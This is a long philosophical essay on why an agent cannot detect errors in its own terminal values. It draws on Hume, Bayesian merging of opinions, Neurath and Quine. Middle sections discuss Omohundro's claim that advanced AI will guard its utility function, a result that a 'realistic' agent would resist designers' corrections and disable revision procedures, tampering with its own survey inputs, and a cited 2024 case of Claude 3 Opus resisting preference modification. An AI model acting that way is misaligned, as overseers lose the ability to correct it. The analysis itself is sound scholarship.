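# Why an agent cannot easily detect errors in its own terminal values

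## What would it mean for a deepest value to be mistaken?

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, an institution or a computer program. An agent wants some things only as a means to others, as a patient takes medicine to get well. Philosophers and AI researchers call these wants instrumental values, and they call what the agent wants for its own sake its terminal values. Agents often discover mistakes about means because they don't get the result they wanted, as when a patient takes a medicine and stays ill. It is much less clear how an agent could discover that one of its terminal values is mistaken, since it seems to have only its own values to judge them by. It is also unclear what would count as such a mistake. There are at least four possible answers, and they require different kinds of evidence.

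### Terminal and instrumental values

In his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguishes terminal from instrumental values with the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on a belief about what her living would lead to.

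Yudkowsky then builds a toy decision system that keeps the two kinds of value apart. A utility function U gives every outcome a number: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. A separate function P gives the probability of each outcome for each action. The system scores an action A by its expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all outcomes O, and it picks the action with the highest score. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, and the system gives the drug. The terminal value sits in U. The instrumental value of penicillin has no entry of its own anywhere, because it follows from U and P together. If the system's beliefs about penicillin reverse, its choice reverses too, and U stays exactly as it was.

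As Yudkowsky points out, nobody can print out the full network of their own values, and a person who takes "reducing crime" to be an ultimate goal may realise after some thought that she wants it for the sake of human lives and happiness. Her mistake was a false belief about which terminal values she has, which is different from having the wrong ones. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry for AI researchers by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, adds that the concept does not usefully apply to all AI systems and may or may not fit living things. The argument about undetectable errors therefore applies most cleanly to an idealised agent with an explicit utility function, and extending it to humans takes further work.

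The same wiki entry gives "intrinsic value" as a synonym for "terminal value", which can cause confusion. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, and complains that philosophers often conflate them. A miser values money for its own sake, but that doesn't make money good in itself. "Terminal" describes the miser's attitude and leaves open whether the attitude is a good one to have. If "terminal" meant "good in itself", a terminal value could not be mistaken by definition.

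### The clinic administrator

Suppose a program divides a clinic's yearly budget among its departments. After treatment, patients rate their satisfaction in a survey, and the program's utility function is the total of those ratings. An infant, a man in a coma and a woman with advanced dementia cannot fill in the survey, so they contribute nothing to the total. The program will spend money on them only where doing so raises somebody else's rating.

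A second program uses the same survey as a proxy for patients' welfare, so it can check the ratings against nurses' pain charts, readmissions and deaths. If better meals push the ratings up in a ward where patients recover more slowly, it has reason to rely less on the ratings. The first program can read the same records just as well, but it values the ratings for themselves, so the records can't show that they are a bad measure of something else it values. It can use the records only to forecast next year's ratings.

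The first program can still make and correct ordinary mistakes. It might buy new chairs for the waiting room, see no change in the ratings and stop buying chairs. That was an error about means. A value error is a mistake in the terminal value itself, and the ratings provide no evidence of whether the program has made one.

### Direction of fit

The usual illustration of how beliefs differ from desires comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. When a list does not match the basket, the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, 1998). Later philosophers named this difference "direction of fit". A belief, like the detective's list, should change to match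 the world, while a person with a desire tries to make the world match it, as the shopper does with his list.

The philosopher Michael Smith tried in 1994 to make the picture more exact. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that p is false, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose its holder to bring p about. The clinic program behaves this way. If it forecasts an average rating of 8 and the surveys come back at 6, it drops the forecast, keeps the utility function and moves some money.

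Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's account fails to explain what beliefs and desires are. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Adding that the driver must accept the appearance as evidence does not help, because accepting something as evidence is already a belief, which is what the account was meant to explain. Some desires don't fit the account either. Sue roots for the San Francisco 49ers, but her desire for them to win disappears when they start to lose.

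These objections seem sound against Smith's definition. They do less to undermine the contrast between belief and desire that matters for terminal values, because Sobel and Copp agree that the two are subject to different norms. If the driver stops to look and finds a real puddle, his belief was wrong. When the 49ers lose, Sue's desire for a win disappears, but the loss doesn't show that she was wrong to want it. Facts can change what someone values without showing that the old values were mistaken.

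Direction of fit does not prove that desires are beyond criticism, either. Anscombe says that if the mismatch between the list and the purchases is the only mistake, it lies in the shopper's performance. This leaves room for the list to be wrong for another reason. For example, a list that includes walnuts is wrong if it is for a dinner whose guest is allergic to them. A terminal value serves no further purpose, so it is hard to say what could make it wrong. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still holds that intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake, are open to reasoned criticism even though they are neither true nor false.

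### Four senses of value error

The clinic program's value might be mistaken because it is morally false. A utility function makes no claim, so the falsehood would lie in the matching claim that only the satisfaction patients report matters in dividing the budget. On this view, there is a moral truth that would hold even if every doctor, patient and program thought otherwise, perhaps that the pain of a patient who cannot speak matters too. Detecting the error means getting evidence of that truth.

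A second possibility is that the agent would not endorse the value after ideal reflection. In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis (2009) proposes roughly that something is a value just in case people like us would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Detecting an error would then mean carrying out the reflection or predicting its result. But Lewis recognizes that his formula raises questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and the answers matter in the clinic example. If ideal conditions are just complete information and flawless reasoning, the program would make better forecasts but keep the same utility function, so its value would contain no error by this standard. A human administrator who had drifted into caring only about ratings might well change after a week on the dementia ward. The ideal conditions could be expanded to allow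 changes to the utility function, but then someone would have to say which changes are improvements, since a brain injury can also change people's values.

Smith once hoped to close this gap by requiring convergence. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that intrinsic desires are not arbitrary only if everyone whose desires and beliefs were immune to reasoned criticism would come to share them. He needed a condition like this because people can have very different desires that are all general, coherent and unified. He now calls this approach a dead end and looks for a better answer in the metaphysics of agency.

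A value can also be mistaken in the sense that it differs from the one an AI system's designers intended. Perhaps the clinic's designers cared about welfare but settled on ratings because ratings are easy to add up. The program could find this error itself through ordinary inquiry, such as reading the design notes or asking the designers. A value can match the designers' intent and still be bad. If they had wanted a program that favours rich patients and got one, it would have no error of this kind. Leaving theology aside, human beings have no designers, so this sense does not apply to them.

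Finally, the value may be impossible to justify to the people it affects. The family of the man in the coma could ask why his bedsores count for nothing, and neither he nor they have any reason to accept the answer that he did not return the form. To detect this sort of error, someone has to explain the policy and the reasons for it to the people who live under it, and weigh their objections. The patients with the strongest complaint cannot voice it, so others must speak for them, or their objections will be left out as they were from the survey.

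### What realists and anti-realists can accept

Which of these count as real errors depends partly on a broader dispute about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes moral realists as thinking that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on human thought. The first sense of error depends on this stronger view, that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist who holds this view can still say that neglect is bad because it hurts, but she denies that anyone's opinion makes it bad.

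The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts the opponents of this view into three groups:

- Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, to call stealing wrong was to express disapproval of it.
- Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth and always miss, much as an atheist thinks of claims about God.
- Non-objectivists think that there are moral facts but that these depend on us, as the price of a diamond does. Everyone could be wrong about whether the stone is carbon. If everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more.

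A realist can accept all four senses of error. She will probably treat the first as basic, and the others as evidence of it or as wrongs that some moral truth explains. Anti-realists have to reject the first sense. One anti-realist position is subjectivism, which the philosopher Barry Stroud describes in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024) as the denial that people can be correct or incorrect in what they value in the way they can be about facts.

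Anti-realists can still accept many of the facts by which a value might be judged mistaken. What the designers meant is a fact, and so is what an agent would endorse once the conditions are specified. A non-objectivist can go further and, following Lewis, hold that facts about endorsement determine what is valuable. She can even claim moral knowledge, since people can know facts that depend on attitudes, such as the price of diamonds. An error theorist will accept the same facts about intention and endorsement but deny that any of them amounts to a moral error. The camps divide over justifiability because it involves a moral question as well as a psychological one. Psychology can address whether informed patients would accept the policy, but an error theorist thinks it is never true that they morally ought to accept it.

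Moral realism gives us no reason to expect value errors to be easier to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its discussion of anti-realism that if objective facts do not depend on our mental activity, they are precisely the ones we could all be mistaken about. If moral facts are independent of us in this way, our values can be false, and nothing guarantees that we would notice. On an anti-realist view, an agent that fails to detect moral falsehood has not missed anything.

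### The thesis

An agent corrects its beliefs by observation, and it corrects its instrumental values by correcting its beliefs. It has no comparable way to correct its terminal values, because it uses those same values to judge whatever it learns. An error in a terminal value can therefore persist however much the agent learns about the world, while the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

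The claim that such errors are hard to detect is weaker than the claim that they are impossible to detect. The agent's usual ways of catching mistakes will not catch these errors, so it needs something extra, such as a conflict among its own values, a doubt about them that it had from the start, or a critic it has some reason to listen to. Showing that detection is impossible would require a separate proof that nothing of this kind could ever work. The clinic program comes close to the impossible case because it has only one value, has no doubt about that value, and gives no weight to objections. Most people have many values, which often conflict.

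Even the program could detect its error in the third sense, by reading the design notes and concluding, correctly, that its designers had meant it to serve patients' welfare. But its utility function gives no weight to what the designers meant, so it would have no reason of its own to stop maximising the ratings.

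## Why can an agent test its beliefs but not its terminal values?

The classic argument that evidence can't refute a desire comes from the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argues that a belief is a kind of copy of the world, so it is false if it doesn't match the world. Passions, his word for desires and emotions, don't copy anything. Being angry, like being thirsty or being a certain height, doesn't refer to anything else, so it can't contradict the truth.

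Hume says we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist, or when it leads a person to choose means that won't achieve the end. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and a friend convinces him that it isn't, the longing stops. Even in these cases, he says, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Where there is no such error, Hume finds nothing irrational even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He means that a person could have this preference without making any mistake about facts or about causes and effects.

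Many philosophers reject Hume's view of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* contrasts desire-based theories of what people ought to do, on which even a madman ought to intend what serves his desires, with value-based theories, on which he presumably ought not to. A value-based theorist thinks that something can refute a desire, but she can still agree with Hume that observation alone never does. The argument about detecting errors needs only this point of agreement.

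### The argument in steps

For an agent with a single fixed utility function, the argument runs as follows.

1. An observation can count against something in an agent's mind only if that thing makes some observations more probable than others.
2. Beliefs about the world do this.
3. Terminal values do not. They rank outcomes without implying anything about which outcomes will occur.
4. So no observation, by itself, counts against a terminal value.
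5. To judge a terminal value in some other way, the agent needs a standard of better and worse.
6. An agent with a single fixed utility function has no such standard except that function.
7. By the standard of any utility function, the best choices are those that maximise it.
8. So the agent's own assessment will favour its present function, whether or not the function is mistaken.
9. So neither observation nor self-assessment gives the agent grounds to correct its terminal value.

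According to the first four steps, terminal values produce no error signal, and according to the next four, self-evaluation is circular. AI researchers often add that an agent has a motive to preserve its present values, but that claim is not in the list and needs its own premises.

### How a belief meets a test

Suppose the clinic program is 90% sure that a new treatment for back pain works. A trial then gives a disappointing result, which had a probability of 0.05 if the treatment works and 0.5 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

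P(works | result) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47.

The program's confidence drops from 90% to about 47%, and a second, independent result of the same kind would lower it to about 8%. The confidence drops because the result was ten times as likely if the treatment fails as if it works. If the two probabilities had been equal, the confidence would have stayed at 90%.

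The 90% was only a starting point, and another agent might have started at 20%. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such differences can disappear with shared evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, sets out the theorem. Two agents with probabilities P and Q watch the same endless stream of data. If Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero, then the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as the observations accumulate, with probability one according to Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both agents can be sure in advance that their forecasts will converge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible.

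The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio converges to a positive limit. If the agents' forecasts continued to differ, new data would keep favouring one agent and changing the ratio, so the forecasts must converge.

A QuantEcon lecture simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, a sceptic gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and an optimist gives it about 0.89. After 600 flips, both expect heads at close to the true rate, and d(n) has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The theorem does not strictly cover a coin with a fixed bias, because both agents gave probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. The lecture explains the convergence with a different theorem.

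Without the condition, merging can fail completely. If one agent is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it's 70%, no number of flips will change either agent's mind, and d(n) stays at 1 forever. Agreement does not guarantee truth, since two agents can make the same mistake. But if Q is the process that really generates the data, the theorem says that an agent's forecasts will approach the right ones, as long as the agent did not rule out in advance anything that might really happen. This is a substantial guarantee, though it leaves open what justifies Bayes' rule itself.

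### Why a utility function has no counterpart

To apply Bayes' rule to the clinic's utility function, the program would need to know how probable the trial result is both if the function is right and if it is wrong. The function supplies neither probability. It scores the outcome in which patients report less pain and the outcome in which they don't, but it does not assign a probability to either.

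Observations can be evidence about a value if the agent already accepts some link between the two. An agent that took its designers' intentions as its standard would treat the design notes as evidence of a mistake. An agent that began unsure of its values, but had a view about what would be evidence for each candidate, could use Bayes' rule to update. In both cases the link comes from outside the utility function, and the clinic program has no such link.

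This is why nothing like the merging theorem holds for values. Two copies of the program could have the same records and the same learning rules, but one maximises reported satisfaction while the other maximises reported satisfaction minus the suffering of patients who cannot report it. After enough data, both will predict the same effects of each possible budget on every patient in the clinic, but they will still choose different budgets.

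### The function as its own judge

The program could also compare its present utility function, U, directly with a rival, U′. It has to choose between two budgets, A and B, and it knows exactly what each would bring about.

| | Budget A | Budget B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported satisfaction | 100 | 80 |
| Unreported suffering | 60 | 0 |
| Score by U | 100 | 80 |
| Score by U′ | 40 | 80 |

The program picks budget A under U and would pick budget B under U′. If it evaluates whether to switch to U′, the result depends on which function it uses, because each scores its own use higher. Under U, switching loses 20, since B is worth 80 and A is worth 100. Under U′, keeping U loses 40, since A is worth 40 and B is worth 80.

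The loss of 40 under U′ can't be compared with the loss of 20 under U, because the size of a utility unit is arbitrary. Dividing every U′ score by ten would shrink the loss from 40 to 4 without changing any choice based on U′. Comparing the two losses would require a common scale, and neither function provides one.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. If a is the option that scores highest by U, and b is the option that some other function would select, then U(a) is at least as great as U(b) by definition. The same holds for wicked functions. A function that counted unreported suffering as the only good thing would score A at 60 and B at 0, so A would also be the right choice by that function's scores.

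Passing a test that every function passes is no evidence that a function is right. The probability of passing is 1 whether the function is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule an observer who was 90% sure that U was right should still be 90% sure after U passes. For the same reason, the circularity does not show that U is mistaken. If U′ is the right function, the favourable result it gives when used to evaluate itself is correct, but the program still cannot learn this by using U.

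### A motive to keep present values

So far the program has only failed to find a fault. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) makes the stronger claim that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it.

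An agent's motive to preserve a value depends on the agent judging the future by what it values now. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares an old joke with a pill that makes people want to commit murder. In the joke, a man says he is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear the stuff. If he came to like spinach, he would lose nothing he cares about, since he objects only to the taste. The pill would also remove a decent person's distaste for killing, but she would refuse it because she cares about the victims, who would still die.

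Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out precisely what else it depends on. In their model an agent acts in steps. Each action has two parts, something that the agent does in the world and the utility function that it will use at the next step. The model lets the agent install any utility function at any time. The paper compares three agents that evaluate their plans differently:

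- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to install a function that gives every outcome the top score.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but it predicts its later actions as if its present way of choosing would stay in place. It is indifferent between changing and not changing, and may damage itself by accident.
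- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, and it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, any change it makes to itself will leave its later actions optimal by the original function.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic version of the agent types the command, but the realistic version doesn't, because it foresees that its future self would then have no reason to win.

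An agent can change its values completely without detecting an error in them. In the clinic, a realistic program predicts that it would pick budget B if it switched to U′. It keeps U because, by U, B scores 80 and A scores 100. An ignorant program wrongly predicts that it would still pick A after the switch, so it scores switching and keeping U equally, at 100. It therefore has no motive to keep U, even though U is its only standard and it has received no signal of an error in U. A hedonistic program would replace U with a function that is always satisfied, also without having found anything wrong with U.

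The motive also requires the agent to care about what happens after the change. If the program cared only about this year's ratings, it would lose nothing according to U by adopting U′ on the last night of December. The agent must also be able to affect whether the change happens. A program with no access to its own code would still face every problem in the numbered argument, but it could not act on a wish to stay the same.

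An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction, but their theorem assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the information that feeds into its utility function. For example, a realistic clinic program might keep U forever but fill in the surveys itself.

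The theorem that an agent will never corrupt its own goals is, in the paper's words, "of little consolation" if those goals were bad to begin with. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its values. If they built in a procedure that revises the function as the agent learns, the agent will want to switch that procedure off.

Omohundro describes three exceptions to his own claim:

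- A utility function may refer to itself. For example, it might reward the agent for the time during which its stored function has the value zero.
- A function may take up so much storage that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worth it.
- An agent may gain by adding a taste for revenge and letting its rivals see it, since they will then be less likely to attack.

In all of these cases, the agent changes its function because the change scores well under its current function, so it is not correcting a mistake it has found.

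### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more recent challenge, arguing that the rationality of choosing good means to one's ends does not require an agent to keep its goals. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and the next morning she no longer cares about the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because she did what her goal required on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

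The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. At that moment she still wanted a blue wall, and she knowingly chose something that would prevent it.

The critic seems right about a Marian who wants the wall to be blue whatever she later comes to want. But people also hold goals more weakly. Someone may intend to finish a novel only for as long as it interests her, and if she foresees getting bored, she has no reason to prevent the boredom. Southan suggests in the discussion that the disagreement may really be about what having a goal means. Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as having its goal in the stronger sense, so their theorem still holds. The objection does show that choosing good means is not enough to produce the motive. The agent must also judge its future by its present goal, including any time when it no longer has that goal.

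In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks how common the motive to keep one's desires would be if we knew nothing about what an agent wanted. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In one case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that she will certainly choose a. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever she prefers of two outcomes. If she changes them, she gets a third outcome, which is prize a with changed desires. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values she places on the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance is two in three.

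Gallow expects the same tendency in many other decisions, but not all. In another case, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one changes her back. She serves her goal best by pressing the left button, even though she then loses that goal. Gallow's results do support the idea that agents tend to preserve their desires, but a two-in-three chance in a simple case is much weaker than Omohundro's "almost all".

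### How far real agents fit the model

Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems will come to resemble utility maximisers even if nobody builds them that way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and ending up no better off. A system able to improve itself would have a reason to remove such circular preferences, and removing all of them would leave it acting as if it had a utility function. The argument applies to systems that can rewrite themselves and does not show that any existing system has a fixed utility function. One participant in the discussion of Southan's paper says that very few people expect AI to work that way, and that a goal will be an emergent property of a complex system.

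An agent without a fixed utility function may still want to preserve its values. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints and comments on material by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an agent with complicated, changing preferences will want them to keep changing in its own way. People revise their moral views, but they would not want someone to replace their capacity for moral reasoning with a passion for titanium cubes. The same piece cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, resisted modification of its preferences. This is some evidence that a system can protect its preferences without an explicit utility function, but it comes from one model and doesn't show how stable or consistent that model's preferences were.

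People have a weaker and less consistent motive to preserve their present values than Everitt's realistic agent does. They often accept changes in their values that they foresee. A student may take up the violin to please her parents, expecting to end up loving it for its own sake, and feel no need to guard against this.

The lack of an error signal carries over to people much better, because it doesn't depend on a fixed utility function. It holds for any value that implies no predictions, however vague or changeable. The circularity carries over only in part, because it depends on the agent having a single standard. A nurse who values both honesty and kindness can use kindness to judge whether her honesty is sometimes cruel. But if the two conflict at a patient's bedside, she can't learn from the patient's chart which should give way.

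## Do factual beliefs rest on the same kind of circle?

When a disappointing trial cut the clinic program's confidence in a back-pain treatment from 90% to about 47%, the program relied on two figures that the trial did not supply: the probability of such a result if the treatment works (0.05) and if it doesn't (0.5). Suppose that a second program has these figures the other way round, because it assumes that good treatments usually do badly in trials. For this program, Bayes' rule gives

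P(works | result) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.455 ≈ 0.99.

The same result raises its confidence from 90% to about 99%.

This is a serious problem for the contrast between beliefs and terminal values. An observation counts against a belief only by some standard of evidence, and an agent cannot check its standards of evidence without using them. The second program could compare its two figures with the records of earlier trials, but it would have to make assumptions about how reliable the records are and whether future trials will resemble past ones. If a utility function is a poor test of itself, a way of reasoning seems to be no better. Either agents are no better at detecting errors in their factual beliefs than in their values, or whatever lets them correct their beliefs might also let them correct their values.

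### Neurath's boat

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued about a version of this problem when its members debated the role in science of "protocol sentences", which record what observers have seen or heard. Rudolf Carnap held that protocol sentences need no verification. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, replied that scientists may have to discard any sentence, including a protocol sentence.

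Neurath imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand records that at 3:16 he saw nothing in the room but a table, while his right hand records that he saw nothing but a bird. Science can't keep both sentences, and there may be no way to tell which one to drop, or whether to drop both. If a protocol can be dropped because it contradicts another protocol, Neurath sees no reason why it couldn't also be dropped because it contradicts a whole system of laws and other protocols.

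Otto Neurath wrote that "we are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea", without ever being able to take it apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best materials. In a version from 1921, he explained that when the sailors remove a beam, they must put in a new one at once, using the rest of the ship as support. The ship stands for everything that scientists accept. Scientists can replace any part of it, and perhaps every part in the end, but while they work on one part they have to rely on others.

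Neurath also describes a sorting machine for protocol sentences. The accepted laws and records drive its gears, and a bell rings when a new protocol contradicts them. Scientists must either replace the protocol or rebuild the machine. It makes no difference whose protocol it is, and Neurath says he might well give up one of his own protocols and adopt one of Kalon's.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine put the sentence about the sailors at the front of his book *Word and Object* (1960) and extended the image to cover standards of evidence as well as the beliefs they support. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains, he denied that philosophers have a standpoint outside science from which to judge or justify its methods. A philosopher who asks whether those methods are any good has to draw on the sciences to answer.

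### Schlick's fairy tale

Neurath's picture is a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The University of Southampton's *Justification* says that, on this view, we can get justified beliefs only from a system of beliefs we already have. Foundationalists think that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, for example because they report an experience, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these.

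Moritz Schlick, another member of the Vienna Circle, thought that Neurath had lost the connection between science and the world. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), Schlick objected that if truth were only agreement among statements, a consistent fairy tale would be as true as a chemistry textbook. The storyteller could set his tale on a distant star, where no observation could contradict it, or he could just as well demand that everyone else change their descriptions of the world to match his. We can also make a contradictory set of statements consistent in many ways, depending on which ones we give up, and the resulting systems contradict each other.

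Schlick considers a rule for choosing between such systems, which is to keep the statements that require the fewest changes elsewhere. He rejects it because we would first have to know which statements to count. We should exclude jokes and lies, and to do that we have to ask where each statement came from.

Schlick gave the most weight to statements a person makes at the moment of observing, such as "here now blue". He considered them certain, but only for that moment. Once written down, the observation becomes a record that might be wrong, so it can't serve as a foundation for knowledge. The momentary statements are useful at the end of an inquiry, as when astronomers predict that a star will line up with the cross wires of a telescope at a certain time and someone looks to see whether it does. Neurath dismissed all this as metaphysical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's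 *Otto Neurath*, he insisted that we can compare statements only with other statements, not with reality.

The fairy tale seems to me a decisive objection to the idea that truth is just consistency. It is less damaging to coherentism about justification, since a coherentist can agree that a story is true only if it matches the world. Neurath also had more than consistency in mind, because his machine sorts the reports of observers. But he has trouble explaining why their reports should go into the machine and a novelist's sentences should not. To explain that, he needs Schlick's point that observation statements are not chosen arbitrarily, but not Schlick's claim that they are certain. An observer doesn't choose whether a star appears in her telescope, even though she may misdescribe what she sees.

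### Induction and the problem of the criterion

Observation cannot remove the circle altogether, because an agent still needs a way to learn from what it observes. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion to decide which of our beliefs amount to knowledge, but we also seem to need examples of knowledge to test the criterion. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Worley, 2021) illustrates the regress with a ruler. Someone who measures an object as three inches long needs a reason to trust the ruler, and then a reason to trust that reason.

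In a comment on Worley's essay, Abram Demski argues that people conflate several questions under this name. One is whether we can know anything for certain, and someone who reasons with probabilities can comfortably answer no. Another is how chains of justification end. Demski points out that every system of beliefs must contain at least one circle, endless chain or unjustified starting point.

Induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, is the standard example of circular reasoning about facts. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. If someone asks why the past should be a guide to the future, we can answer that it has been a good guide so far, but that answer itself relies on induction.

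In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts that Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she began by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she knew that the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. Whether the same nine draws lead her to expect red or white depends on her starting assumption.

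Yudkowsky then imagines beings who reason in the second way about everything, so the more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. Their forecasts never seem to come true. When someone asks why they keep using this method, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" By their standards this is an excellent reason, because they treat past failure as evidence that the method will work next time.

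He does not think anyone could argue these beings out of their method from a neutral starting point, any more than one could explain an argument to a rock. He defends induction by saying that we can examine our reasoning only with the minds we have, and that doing so is different from declaring an assumption off limits. He also thinks some circles are worse than others. One example is a sheet of paper with the sentences "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". If believing the sheet were a way to learn about atoms, people could learn what the universe is like while sitting in a living room with the blinds drawn. There is no plausible account of how that would work, but there is one for brains that use induction, because natural selection would quickly have removed animals that reasoned like the strange beings.

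This story relies on induction too, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects induction. Demski agrees with Yudkowsky's answer but thinks most readers will finish the essay without a working test for telling good circles from bad ones, a distinction Yudkowsky leaves to common sense.

I think a useful test is whether a method could fail by its own standards. Yudkowsky says that if the future stopped resembling the past and he somehow survived, he would have to start questioning induction. A person who relies on induction therefore takes a risk, because a long run of failed forecasts would give her reason, by her own standards, to trust it less. The clinic program takes no such risk with its utility function, which passes its own test whatever the world is like. The strange beings do take a kind of risk, but they would lose trust in their method only if it started to work.

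### Moral observation

Quine thought that we can revise our standards of evidence only from within, like sailors rebuilding Neurath's ship at sea, but he also thought that science had an advantage over ethics. In a 1978 essay, he regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientific theory predicts an event, and nature determines whether it happens. The acts a moral code applies to are observable too, but we have only our moral standards to judge them by. Quine concluded that science keeps some claim to correspond to the facts, while ethics has to rely on coherence. In *Quine on Ethics*, Alican (2021) divides this criticism into claims about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and argues that they all depend on the role of observation.

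The philosopher Owen Flanagan replied that moral acts have consequences, which people can observe. Alican answers that we need moral values to sort those consequences into good and bad, and we don't observe those values. Alican's answer seems right. The clinic program can observe that a new budget leads to more bedsores among patients in comas, but its utility function gives those bedsores no weight.

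Morton White, once Quine's colleague at Harvard, suggested that feelings can play the part in ethics that sensations play in science. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) describes White's main example. A woman who has had an abortion believes that it is wrong to take a human life and that a fetus is a human being. Together these beliefs imply that she did something wrong, but she doesn't feel that she did. White compares her with a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. Just as the scientist can question his theory, his earlier observations or his eyes, the woman can give up her moral principle, her belief about fetuses or even a law of logic, or decide that her feeling is mistaken.

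Quine answered in 1986 that moral sentences still don't work like observation reports. English speakers agree about "It's raining" when they are in the same rain. They might also agree on sight that some acts, such as stealing a wreath, are outrageous. But whether other acts are outrageous depends on background information that not every witness has. White replied that this is a matter of degree, as Quine accepted. Scientists who measure wavelengths may say "That's green" on the basis of instrument readings that other people know nothing about.

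Sinclair partly agrees with White. He thinks some moral sentences are close enough to sensory experience to test moral claims, but that feelings of obligation can't test them directly because those feelings depend on prior beliefs about what is right.

White has a good case that observation is a matter of degree. But agreement on moral sentences is a poor test of whether shared values are correct. If everyone in a town learned the same values as children, they will condemn the same acts on sight, including any harmless ones they learned to hate. They also agree when it is raining, but whether it is raining doesn't depend on their agreement.

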